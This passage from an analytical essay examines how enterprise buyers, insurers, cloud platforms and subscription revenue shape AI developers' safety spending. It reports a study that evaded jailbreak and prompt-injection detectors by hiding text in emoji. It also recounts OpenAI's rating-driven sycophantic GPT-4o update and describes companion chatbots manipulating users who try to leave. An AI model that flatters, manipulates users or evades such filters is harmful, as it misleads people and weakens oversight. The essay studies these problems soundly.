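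The hospital also needs audit logs, which record every file the agent opened, every action it took and who authorised it. If a letter goes to the wrong patient, the log should show why. The developer has to build the storage, protect the logs from tampering and let the hospital send them to its own security software. This is also reliability and security work. The logs could help the developer's researchers catch an agent that was hiding its actions, but the hospital's data terms may well stop them from reading the logs.

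### Who pays when the agent is wrong

An indemnity is a promise to cover a customer's losses from certain legal claims. In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offered business customers some indemnity against copyright claims over their models' output. Microsoft's applied only if the customer used the content filters built into its products. An indemnity gives a developer a reason to spend on product safety, because every claim that a filter prevents saves the developer money.

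The hospital is probably more worried about patient injuries than about copyright. If the agent writes down the wrong dose and a patient is hurt, the copyright indemnity doesn't apply, and software contracts commonly cap the supplier's other liability at about a year's fees. Under that cap, a hospital that pays $2 million a year and loses a $12 million lawsuit would have to find at least $10 million elsewhere.

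It would normally turn to its insurers, but some of them have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wordings are widely used by American liability insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, and another does the same for claims over products and completed work. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces Verisk's definition, which covers any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. The hospital's letters would clearly fall within that definition.

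Some insurers have gone further. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion for directors' liability, professional errors and fiduciary liability applies to AI use by any person or company. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes other policies that exclude claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's actual or alleged use of generative AI. Under that wording, a hospital could lose cover for a mistake in which AI played only a small part.

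It isn't yet clear how many customers will lose cover. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, has seen insurers increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use the Verisk forms, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). McMullin expects rapid adoption but told Carrier Management (2026) that "we just don't know" how broad the exclusions will be. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that other policies, such as cyber or property insurance, may still pay when an AI failure interrupts a business.

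A hospital without insurance has more reason to demand a larger indemnity, or better proof that the AI agent is safe. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells both such proof and insurance. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic.

AIUC-1 is AIUC's standard for agents. An auditor examines the supplier's policies, controls and technical safeguards, and testers run thousands of simulated attacks on the agent every quarter. According to LRQA, a firm that sells these audits, the standard covers jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), prompt injection and invented answers. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get insurance through AIUC-1, and Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* puts the number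 of simulations at more than 5,000. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that suppliers could show the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry, where buyers look up their security credentials.

AIUC-1 improves on the older certificates because testers attack the agent. However, Zeltser objects that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents.

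That answer is reasonable for ordinary accidents if the possible payouts are large compared with what AIUC earns from certificates. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer pays only up to the policy's limit. The early adopters that LRQA names, ElevenLabs, UiPath and Intercom, are known for agents and business applications rather than the largest general-purpose models. A company like OpenAI or Anthropic will mostly feel this pressure indirectly, when such firms ask for a model that helps them get certified.

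### Pilot and renewal

The hospital now tries the agent in one department, where doctors count the mistakes they have to correct. The developer sends engineers to make the agent more reliable by adjusting it and fixing the problems the doctors find. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, found that 47% of the AI purchases companies seriously explored went into regular use, compared with 25% for ordinary software. However, Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, cites a survey of 1,303 people by the research firm Gartner, in which only 22% of organisations had spread AI across several business units or put it at the centre of their work.

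Many companies don't follow the hospital's sequence. Tully and colleagues estimate that 27% of spending on AI applications starts with employees who adopt a tool before their employer has bought it, compared with 7% for other software. If they include people who pay with their own credit cards, the share may be close to 40%. The questionnaire and the certificates come late or never for that part of business revenue.

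The hospital can threaten to leave when the contract comes up for renewal, but by then the threat is usually weaker. Some companies in Wang and colleagues' 2025 survey had written long instructions and built guardrails around one model, and were reluctant to switch because they would have to test everything again. The safeguards a customer builds therefore help tie it to its supplier. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, found that only 11% of the companies it surveyed had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier.

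A developer that wants renewals therefore has a reason to make upgrades safe for existing customers. It needs staff to compare each new model with the last on customers' own tasks, and to keep old models running while customers move. The hospital will also care about price. Sweeney warns that generous introductory prices often end in a surprise at renewal, and Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises companies to resist long contracts so that they can still leave.

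### Why companies choose or drop a model

Much of the public survey evidence on AI buyers comes from investors in AI developers. Menlo Ventures, where Tully and colleagues work, has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz, the source of both surveys by Wang and colleagues, has invested in OpenAI.

Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz have each published market-share estimates that favor a company they invested in. In December 2025, Tully and colleagues at Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on large language models and OpenAI 27%. The next month, Wang and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz put OpenAI's share at about 56%. Both estimates could be roughly right, because Menlo's includes startups, which spend heavily on coding, while Andreessen Horowitz surveyed only companies with at least $500 million in revenue. But a reader who saw only one estimate would get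 the wrong idea of who was ahead.

The result most favourable to safety is also the oldest. Willison (2024) quotes a Menlo survey in which 46% of organisations gave "security and safety considerations" as a reason for moving to a new model, compared with 44% for price and 42% for performance. The gaps are small, and the answer combines two very different concerns, so a head of IT who chose it may have been thinking only of data leaks.

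Later surveys put performance first. Menlo's July 2025 report describes companies moving to the best model even when older ones had become ten times cheaper, and doesn't mention safety among their reasons. Wang and colleagues heard a lot about security in their 2025 interviews, and concluded that security and cost had both become more important relative to accuracy. One executive told them that most models were now good enough for most tasks, so price mattered more.

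Price has probably become more important since then. An AI consultant told Axios in 2026 about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that the share of companies that considered the price of processing text when choosing AI infrastructure rose from 11% in August to 23% in September. A doubling in one month may be partly noise, and the question was about infrastructure, not models.

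EY (2026) reports something closer to a preference for safety. Senior leaders told the consultancy they would accept higher costs and slower rollouts to protect their data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on a single supplier. However, EY sells advice on these subjects, and it is easier for leaders to say they would accept higher costs than to budget for them.

| Survey | Who answered | Sponsor's interest | Safety against performance and price |
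|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo, 2024 (quoted by Willison) | Organisations using AI models | Investor in Anthropic | "Security and safety" 46%, price 44%, performance 42% |
| Wang and colleagues, June 2025 | 100 chief information officers in 15 industries | Investor in OpenAI | Security and cost gaining on accuracy |
| Menlo Ventures, July 2025 | 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and startups | Investor in Anthropic | Performance ahead of price; safety not mentioned as a reason |
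| Tully and colleagues, December 2025 | About 500 US decision-makers | Investor in Anthropic | Not ranked; coding ability explains Anthropic's lead |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | 100 executives at large companies, not a random sample | Investor in OpenAI | Not ranked; capability explains Anthropic's gains |
| VentureBeat, September 2026 | People at organisations with 100 or more employees, and their consultants | News outlet | Price rising; infrastructure only |
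| EY, December 2026 | Senior leaders in the US | Consultancy | Data control ahead of speed and cost |

These surveys are rough guides. Even with a random sample, 100 answers give a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Menlo's July 2025 report and both reports by Wang and colleagues summarise the answers without giving the full wording of the questions, which matters a lot for a word as vague as "safety". On this evidence, buyers care most about performance, then about price, which is becoming more important to them. They insist on security but rarely choose between models because of it. The investors' surveys do not report whether buyers care about catastrophic risk.

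### Whether a reputation for safety wins contracts

People often claim that Anthropic's reputation for safety wins it business. InterCapital, an investment site, credits the company's legal form, independent trust and safety research with making it the "default choice" in finance, law, defence and healthcare, but names no contract as evidence. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus gives Claude's written rules on safety and honesty as a reason businesses choose it, though a company selling shares has an incentive to describe its customers this way.

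Actual contracts would be better evidence, but companies seldom explain publicly why they chose a supplier. The best-known case comes from one of the industries on InterCapital's list, and in it the customer wanted fewer safeguards. The US Defense Department broke with Anthropic in early 2026 after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Coding ability explains Anthropic's growth better than its reputation for safety does. Menlo's estimates of Anthropic's share of business spending rose from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. Anthropic already had that reputation in 2023, but its models improved afterwards, starting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, which programmers quickly adopted. By the end of 2025, Tully and colleagues put Anthropic's share of the coding market at 54%, compared with 21% for OpenAI.

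Wang and colleagues give the same explanation, although their firm has invested in Anthropic's main rival. Their 2026 survey found that Anthropic was strongest in software development and data analysis, and that 75% of its customers were using its most advanced models. Analysts outside both firms agree. Forrester attributes the spread of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to its ability to reason through many steps of a software project. PitchBook (2026) rates Anthropic's competitive position highly, partly because of a ten-point lead over OpenAI in a coding test. When that advantage shrank in the third quarter of 2026, growth slowed too. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period of poor model quality at Anthropic compared with its rivals.

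Some critics doubt that the reputation was ever deserved. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, describes a "veneer of safety" that Anthropic used to market itself and then dropped when it loosened one of its core safety commitments. Anthropic would presumably have been slower to change this commitment if it had believed the commitment was winning large contracts.

Safety could still affect sales in a way that surveys miss. A hospital might reject any developer without a SOC 2 report before comparing prices. If later asked why it chose the winner, it might mention the quality of the letters the product writes but not security, because all the remaining bidders had passed the security checks. Trust also helps suppliers that a company already knows. In the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, 65% of companies preferred established suppliers when available, for reasons that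 included trust and simpler procurement.

A developer's first spending on business safeguards brings in a lot of revenue, because without them it can't sell to hospitals or banks at all. Beyond that point the return drops sharply, because a hospital doesn't check things such as whether a model deceives people.

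## Models sold through cloud platforms

A hospital that doesn't want to put a new AI developer through procurement can buy the developer's model from a cloud company it already uses. Amazon sells models through Bedrock, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Microsoft sells them through Foundry, part of its Azure cloud, and Google through the Agent Platform in Google Cloud. The hospital's software sends a patient's records to the cloud company's API and gets a draft letter back.

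### Who runs the model and who gets paid

A hospital that buys a model through a cloud platform signs its main contract with the cloud company and pays through its existing cloud bill, though it usually has to accept the developer's terms of use as well. Who runs the model depends on the platform. On Bedrock, AWS runs Claude on its own servers, and until June 2026 Anthropic did not see what customers typed or what Claude answered, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Microsoft similarly runs OpenAI's models on Azure. But when Claude launched on Microsoft's Foundry in November 2025, Anthropic ran the model and Microsoft handled access and billing. Two hospitals that buy the same model through different clouds could therefore be sending their patients' records to different companies.

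When a cloud company sells Anthropic's models, it keeps part of the price, and Anthropic lists that share as an expense, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

This share can make safety work less profitable for the developer. In the earlier invented example, a $10 million guardrail brought in $25 million of extra renewals, worth $12.5 million in profit at a 50% margin. Suppose all those renewals went through a cloud platform that kept 20% of the price, and the developer's other costs stayed the same. The developer's margin would fall to 30% and its profit to $7.5 million, which is less than the guardrail costs, so it would no longer build it. The platform would then lose the $5 million it would have collected without paying for the guardrail, which gives it a reason to share the cost or build one itself.

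Cloud companies also earn money from Claude when customers buy it directly from Anthropic, because Anthropic buys computing from them. Anthropic has committed to buy at least $269 billion of computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Rijo's report on its prospectus.

### The filters that cloud companies sell

Each of the three cloud companies sells guardrails that check the text going into and out of a model. The prices below are 2025 list prices, converted to a common unit. The conversion for Google assumes about four characters per token, the small piece of text by which AI companies measure usage.

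| Product | What it checks | Approximate price per million characters |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | Hateful, sexual or violent text; attacks on the model; topics the customer has banned; personal data; whether an answer matches its source documents | 15 cents for the basic content filter; some other checks cost extra |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | Hateful, sexual or violent text and self-harm, each scored for severity; jailbreaks and prompt injection; copied material; unsupported answers | 38 cents for basic text checks |
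| Google's Model Armor | Jailbreaks and prompt injection; harmful text; personal data; dangerous web links | 2.5 cents, after a free monthly allowance |

These prices are low for a customer like the hospital. If each discharge letter involves 53,000 characters of records and drafting, checking a million letters would cost about $8,000 with Amazon's basic filter, $20,000 with Microsoft's and $1,300 with Google's. The hospital would probably worry more about delays and filters that block legitimate medical text, since a crude classifier can flag a surgeon's notes as violent. The price depends on the amount of text, not the model, so filtering raises a customer's bill by a larger percentage when the model is cheap.

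Independent tests of these products are scarce, and the best-known one is unflattering. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (2025), William Hackett and colleagues tested six detection systems, including the part of Azure AI Content Safety that looks for jailbreaks and prompt injection. They disguised attacks by altering characters (for example, hiding text inside emoji) or changing the words the detector relied on most. Some of these methods evaded a detector every time. Several of the researchers worked for Mindgard, which sells security testing and so benefits when customers worry about their filters. Microsoft may have improved its detector since then. The test didn't cover Amazon's or Google's product, so it can't show which cloud's filter is best.

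Even a perfect filter of this kind would mostly address product safety and security. It could stop a letter from revealing another patient's name, but it isn't designed to detect whether the model behaves differently when unmonitored.

### How the duties divide

Microsoft has published the most detail on who is responsible for what. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes how the company revised its internal AI rules to include separate chapters for developers and deployers, with different requirements for models, platforms and applications. When Microsoft sells AI as a platform, it takes responsibility for the computers and hosting. The customer's contract includes Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct*, which requires customers to detect fraudulent users and put strong technical controls on their applications' inputs and outputs.

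Testing for dangerous abilities falls mainly to the model's developer. In voluntary commitments from July 2023, Microsoft (2023) promised to have independent experts test its own highly capable new models before release, including for dangerous capabilities. For the OpenAI models it resold, it promised to refer customers to the results OpenAI made available. This sensibly avoids duplicate work, but a customer who buys from Microsoft may get no second assessment of the model.

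For the hospital, the duties might divide like this:

| Risk | Developer | Cloud platform | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A referral letter contains a hidden instruction | Trains the model to ignore it | Sells a filter | Turns the filter on and limits what the agent can do |
| Someone steals patient records | Protects any data it receives | Secures the servers | Controls staff access |
| A user plans an attack over many sessions | Looks for patterns, if it can see the traffic | Runs automated abuse detection | Checks who its users are |
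| The model has dangerous abilities or hidden goals | Tests before release | Passes on the results or refuses to sell the model | Can check very little |

The third risk is the one most likely to fall between companies, because spotting it depends on who keeps the conversations.

### Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

Before June 2026, Anthropic could see misuse of Claude more easily on its own service than on Bedrock. It kept conversations from its consumer plans, and from API customers unless they had arranged for "zero data retention", so its staff had a chance of spotting an attack planned over many sessions. On Bedrock, only AWS could have spotted such an attack, because the conversations never left Amazon's systems.

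Bedrock's customers liked that arrangement. InfoQ writes that the guarantee was what got Bedrock through procurement and legal review at many companies.

Anthropic changed the arrangement on June 9, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anyone using these models had to let Anthropic keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days and have people review flagged content. Anthropic said it needed the data to catch new kinds of attack and jailbreaks that got past its automatic filters. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to its own service and to all three clouds. Older Claude models stayed under the old terms, so Anthropic's staff might read a Bedrock customer's conversations with one Claude model but never see those with another.

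Customers could refuse only by giving up the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, if a customer had set its account to keep no data, Bedrock would block any request to a model that required retention. Bedrock also logged activity on the new models under a different label, so a customer whose security software watched only for the old label would miss someone turning data sharing on. A company could use a setting to block data sharing across all its accounts, but Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, complained that AWS had promoted the new models loudly while "the guardrail didn't even get a footnote".

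Hospitals faced a legal problem as well as a technical one. A hospital using Bedrock already had a health-privacy contract with AWS, but InfoQ reports that it was unclear whether the hospital now also needed one with Anthropic, or whether Anthropic would offer one for Bedrock.

Anthropic replaced its data retention requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 in September, after discussions with more than 100 enterprise customers. Many of them, especially in regulated industries, "found it difficult to use models with data retention", according to a company statement in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Under the new policy, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, eligible customers still have to keep conversations for 30 days, but on servers they choose, including their cloud company's. This is a decent compromise if the attacker is an outsider who has stolen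 a hospital's login. It would work less well if the customer were the attacker, because the customer would hold the evidence, but Anthropic reduces that risk by deciding which organisations are eligible.

### What a seller of many models gains from safety

A cloud platform has good reason to pay for safety tools that work on every model it sells. Suppose a platform earns $100 million a year from each of ten models. A filter that raises sales of all ten by 1% brings in $10 million. If the platform instead funds alignment research on one model and that model's sales rise by 5%, it gains at most $5 million. It gains only $1 million if four-fifths of the new sales come from customers who switched from another model in the same catalogue.

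The model's developer would count those switching customers as new business, so it has more reason than the platform to make its own model safer. A platform's competitors would also benefit from any research it funded. If Amazon paid to make Claude more trustworthy, Google and Microsoft would have a better product to sell too.

Cloud companies do some work on catastrophic risk, but their incentive to do it comes mainly from building models or owning part of a developer. Google sells its own Gemini models alongside Claude, and Google and Amazon both own stakes in Anthropic that gain value if Claude does well on any cloud. Microsoft also trains models, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how it assesses risks to national security and large-scale public safety. Microsoft's process includes modelling how a dangerous capability could cause harm and using the results to guide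 tests. None of the three companies publishes what it spends on either kind of safety, so this argument about incentives is based on what they sell and say.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues for the platform's kind of safety in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026). He says a company should treat an advanced model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or whose account a criminal might take over. The company should give the model an identity, limit its permissions, record what it does and ensure that an authorised person can always stop it mid-task. These controls have to sit outside the model because it shouldn't be able to tamper with them.

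Nadella explicitly sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and starts with engineering. This is close to what one would expect from Microsoft's incentives, since the company already sells software for managing employees' identities and permissions and can sell it again for agents. In the essay, Nadella also recommends "model diversity", meaning that no important result should depend on a single model and no model should check its own work. Customers who follow that advice must buy at least two models, which benefits Microsoft because it sells many. Nadella repeated the argument in November to an audience at Commonwealth Bank in Sydney, and banks are the kind of customer that would pay for such controls (Neely, 2026, *Treat your AI models as insider risk*).

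The advice can still be right even though it suits Microsoft. Someone worried about loss of control would want most of the same measures, since an emergency stop works whether the model is malfunctioning, hijacked or pursuing its own goals. Nadella also calls it "non-negotiable" that models show their reasoning in a form people can follow, a demand that developers have to meet because no outside filter can. However, customers' controls protect only customers' systems, so they don't reduce the risk from a model that its developer is using internally, perhaps months before any cloud platform sells it.

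Microsoft's draft rules for its own models cover model behavior in more detail. On September 14, 2026, the company opened a six-week public consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

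Microsoft's AI code of conduct ranks above the policies of the business that deploys the model, which in turn rank above the user's preferences. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, sets out the main requirements. A model must never resist correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors. It must stop autonomous work at an agreed point and wait for new permission. To guard against prompt injection, text in a web page or file has no authority over the model by default. A model must fail a task rather than seriously violate the code to complete it.

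Several of these rules deal with loss of control, so the draft is evidence that Microsoft cares about more than filters. But it covers only the company's MAI models, and Hennis points out that it doesn't extend to other companies' models merely because Microsoft uses or hosts them. A programmer using GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, could switch from an MAI model to a Claude model, which the draft doesn't cover. Microsoft could make basic versions of these rules a condition for selling any model on Foundry. That would take little research, but a developer that refused could still sell through Amazon or Google.

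Microsoft said in September that it wasn't yet using the draft code to train even its own models, and that it planned a revised version towards the end of the year to guide models in 2027 and beyond. Training a model to give up on a task is likely to cost more than writing the rule, particularly if business customers compare models by how many tasks they finish.

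## Consumer subscriptions and the pull of engagement

Consumers buy AI without sending questionnaires, asking for certificates or running pilot projects. Developers learn what these customers want mainly from which answers they like, how often they come back and when they stop paying.

### What a flat fee rewards

In 2026 OpenAI sold ChatGPT Go at $8 a month, Plus at $20, and Pro at $100, $200 or $500, according to the marketing site Airefs. Heavy users pay no more than light ones on the same plan, so OpenAI loses $10 a month on someone who pays $20 and uses $30 of computing power. Usage limits and the expensive Pro tiers reduce such losses.

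Subscribers who stop using a chatbot are more profitable at first, because they still pay but cost the developer less to serve. Eventually, though, they notice the charge and cancel. Engagement, meaning how often, how long and how loyally people use a product, therefore costs the developer money now but brings in more later.

How much more depends on cancellations. If a steady share c of subscribers cancels each month, the average subscriber stays for 1/c months and pays a total of the monthly fee divided by c. The figures below are invented and assume a $20 monthly plan whose subscribers each use $8 of computing power a month at first.

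| | Monthly cancellations | Average stay | Revenue per subscriber | Computing cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 5% | 20 months | $400 | $160 | $240 |
| More engaging, same use | 4% | 25 months | $500 | $200 | $300 |
| More engaging, use up 25% | 4% | 25 months | $500 | $250 | $250 |

Cutting the monthly cancellation rate by one percentage point raises revenue per subscriber by a quarter. Use could rise by 30% before the extra computing cost offset the gain.

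Real cancellation rates seem to be in this range. YipitData, which tracks purchases through emailed receipts, found that 80.4% of people who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025 were still paying for it six months later. This means about 3.6% cancelled each month. At that rate, the average subscriber on a $20 monthly plan would bring in about $560 before cancelling. Actual revenue may be lower, because some cancellations may not show up in the receipts.

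Habit also turns free users into subscribers. *ChatGPT reaches 900M weekly active users* (Malik, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers in February 2026. If 1% of the other 850 million had started paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have gained $170 million a month in revenue.

OpenAI expected many of its new subscribers to choose Go, its cheaper $8 plan. Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* reports that the $20 Plus plan had brought in most of the company's revenue for three years, but that OpenAI forecast tens of millions of people would downgrade. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI forecasts 80% drop in ChatGPT Plus as cheaper tier takes over* (2026), the company projected that Plus would shrink from 44 million subscribers to about 9 million during 2026, while Go would grow from 3 million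 to 112 million. The earlier estimate of $17 a month per paying user in the third quarter suggests that the shift has been slower than projected, though a few people on $500 plans could also raise the average. An $8 fee covers much less computing than a $20 one, but Go also carries ads, so heavy use brings in some revenue as well as adding to costs.

### How users' approval reaches the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

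The weight given to each signal can determine whether training rewards honesty or flattery. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for how much users like it, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the reward, the honest reply earns more, 7.4 to 6.6. If the two count equally, the flattering reply earns more, 7.5 to 6.5. With these scores, once liking counts for more than a third of the reward, training pushes the model towards sycophancy, which is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them more than the facts justify.

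OpenAI also considers users' approval when it decides what to release. It runs standard tests and safety evaluations on a new version, and experienced staff chat with it to see whether it feels right, which they call a "vibe check". It then gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

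Ratings appeal to the people running these tests because they are fast. To tell reliably whether an update had changed monthly cancellations from 4% to 4.2%, a developer would need roughly 150,000 subscribers in each group and a month of waiting. Thumbs-up ratings start arriving within minutes, but they measure whether someone liked an answer before that person has had time to act on it.

### The flattering update of April 2025

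On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly complained that the model flattered them absurdly. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

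OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The second, published on May 2, was much more specific and said that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

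OpenAI also admitted that its release checks did not test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in the A/B test liked it. It later called the decision "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

The *New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and found that usage figures had also counted in the update's favour (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Four employees said that users who tried the version, which staff called HH, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone had warned that HH was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI's own account lists "usage patterns" among the things A/B tests measure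 but doesn't give those results for this update, so the evidence about daily returns comes only from the employees.

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to its March version, which Altman also considered too sycophantic, because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. In August it released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users complained that it was cold.

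In October, when OpenAI already faced lawsuits over users who had died, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote an OpenAI spokesperson who said the company watches whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". People often do return for that reason, but the return rate counts those who come back for praise in the same way.

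The episode led OpenAI to spend money on product safety by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, the year before its first commercial sales, so paying customers can't have prompted it.

Ratings may also be blamed too much for sycophancy in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three benchmarks. The models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score before training on people's preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The example answers that developers choose for the earlier stage may therefore matter more. But none of the models learned from the live ratings of hundreds of millions of users, so the study doesn't contradict OpenAI's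 explanation of HH.

### Whether people prefer flattery

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The paper began by comparing 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On posts where a Reddit community had judged the writer in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

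The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People who got the endorsing chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

A subscription business would notice a 13% gap, but this one is based only on what people said they would do after one conversation. Some of it may also reflect dislike of being told off, because the comparison chatbot disapproved of them.

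In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

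In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. They also became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Chatbots compete partly with friends and family, so one that makes users less satisfied with those relationships should retain subscribers well.

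The main contrary evidence is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people tasks such as dividing money or forecasting share prices, and let them consult either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The choice of model had a larger effect, with people 5.6 points more likely to want the newer GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o.

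These results conflict less than they appear to. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it, so their experiment tested whether people want more flattery than they get now. The other two studies compared flattery with neutrality or disapproval, on personal matters where being understood counts for more. People probably like a moderate amount of flattery, at least when they talk about their own lives. If so, developers have little commercial reason to make their chatbots more sycophantic, but they have a reason not to remove the sycophancy that is already there.

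Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, and the size of this slant had shown no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy scores in Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

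More capable models seem to resist one kind of sycophancy. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports how often 17 models reversed their stance on a topic. The rates ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for the small Mistral-7B, and more capable models reversed less often. Businesses would want this improvement too, since a model that abandons a correct answer under pressure is unreliable. But a model that holds its position can still start out too favorable to the user's side.

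### Companions that resist a goodbye

Engagement is nearly the whole product for companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) used an AI model to play the user in 1,200 conversations across six popular apps, and ended each with a farewell. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the farewell were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Some implied that the user was leaving too early or hurting the companion, and others hinted at a secret or described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and was the only one that sold no premium extras.

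To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a polite farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the companion said it had one more thing to mention before they left, they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Curiosity explained much of the increase, and enjoyment explained none of it. People often responded to the other tactics with anger.

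Another experiment tested whether such replies would drive customers away. On a 100-point scale of intention to quit an imaginary app, people who read a neutral farewell averaged 46. The average was 74 when the companion grabbed the user's arm and 70 when it begged the user to stay, but 43 when it hinted at something left to say, which was no worse than the neutral farewell. The threat of cancellation may therefore deter developers from using the crude tactics but not the hint, which is the most effective.

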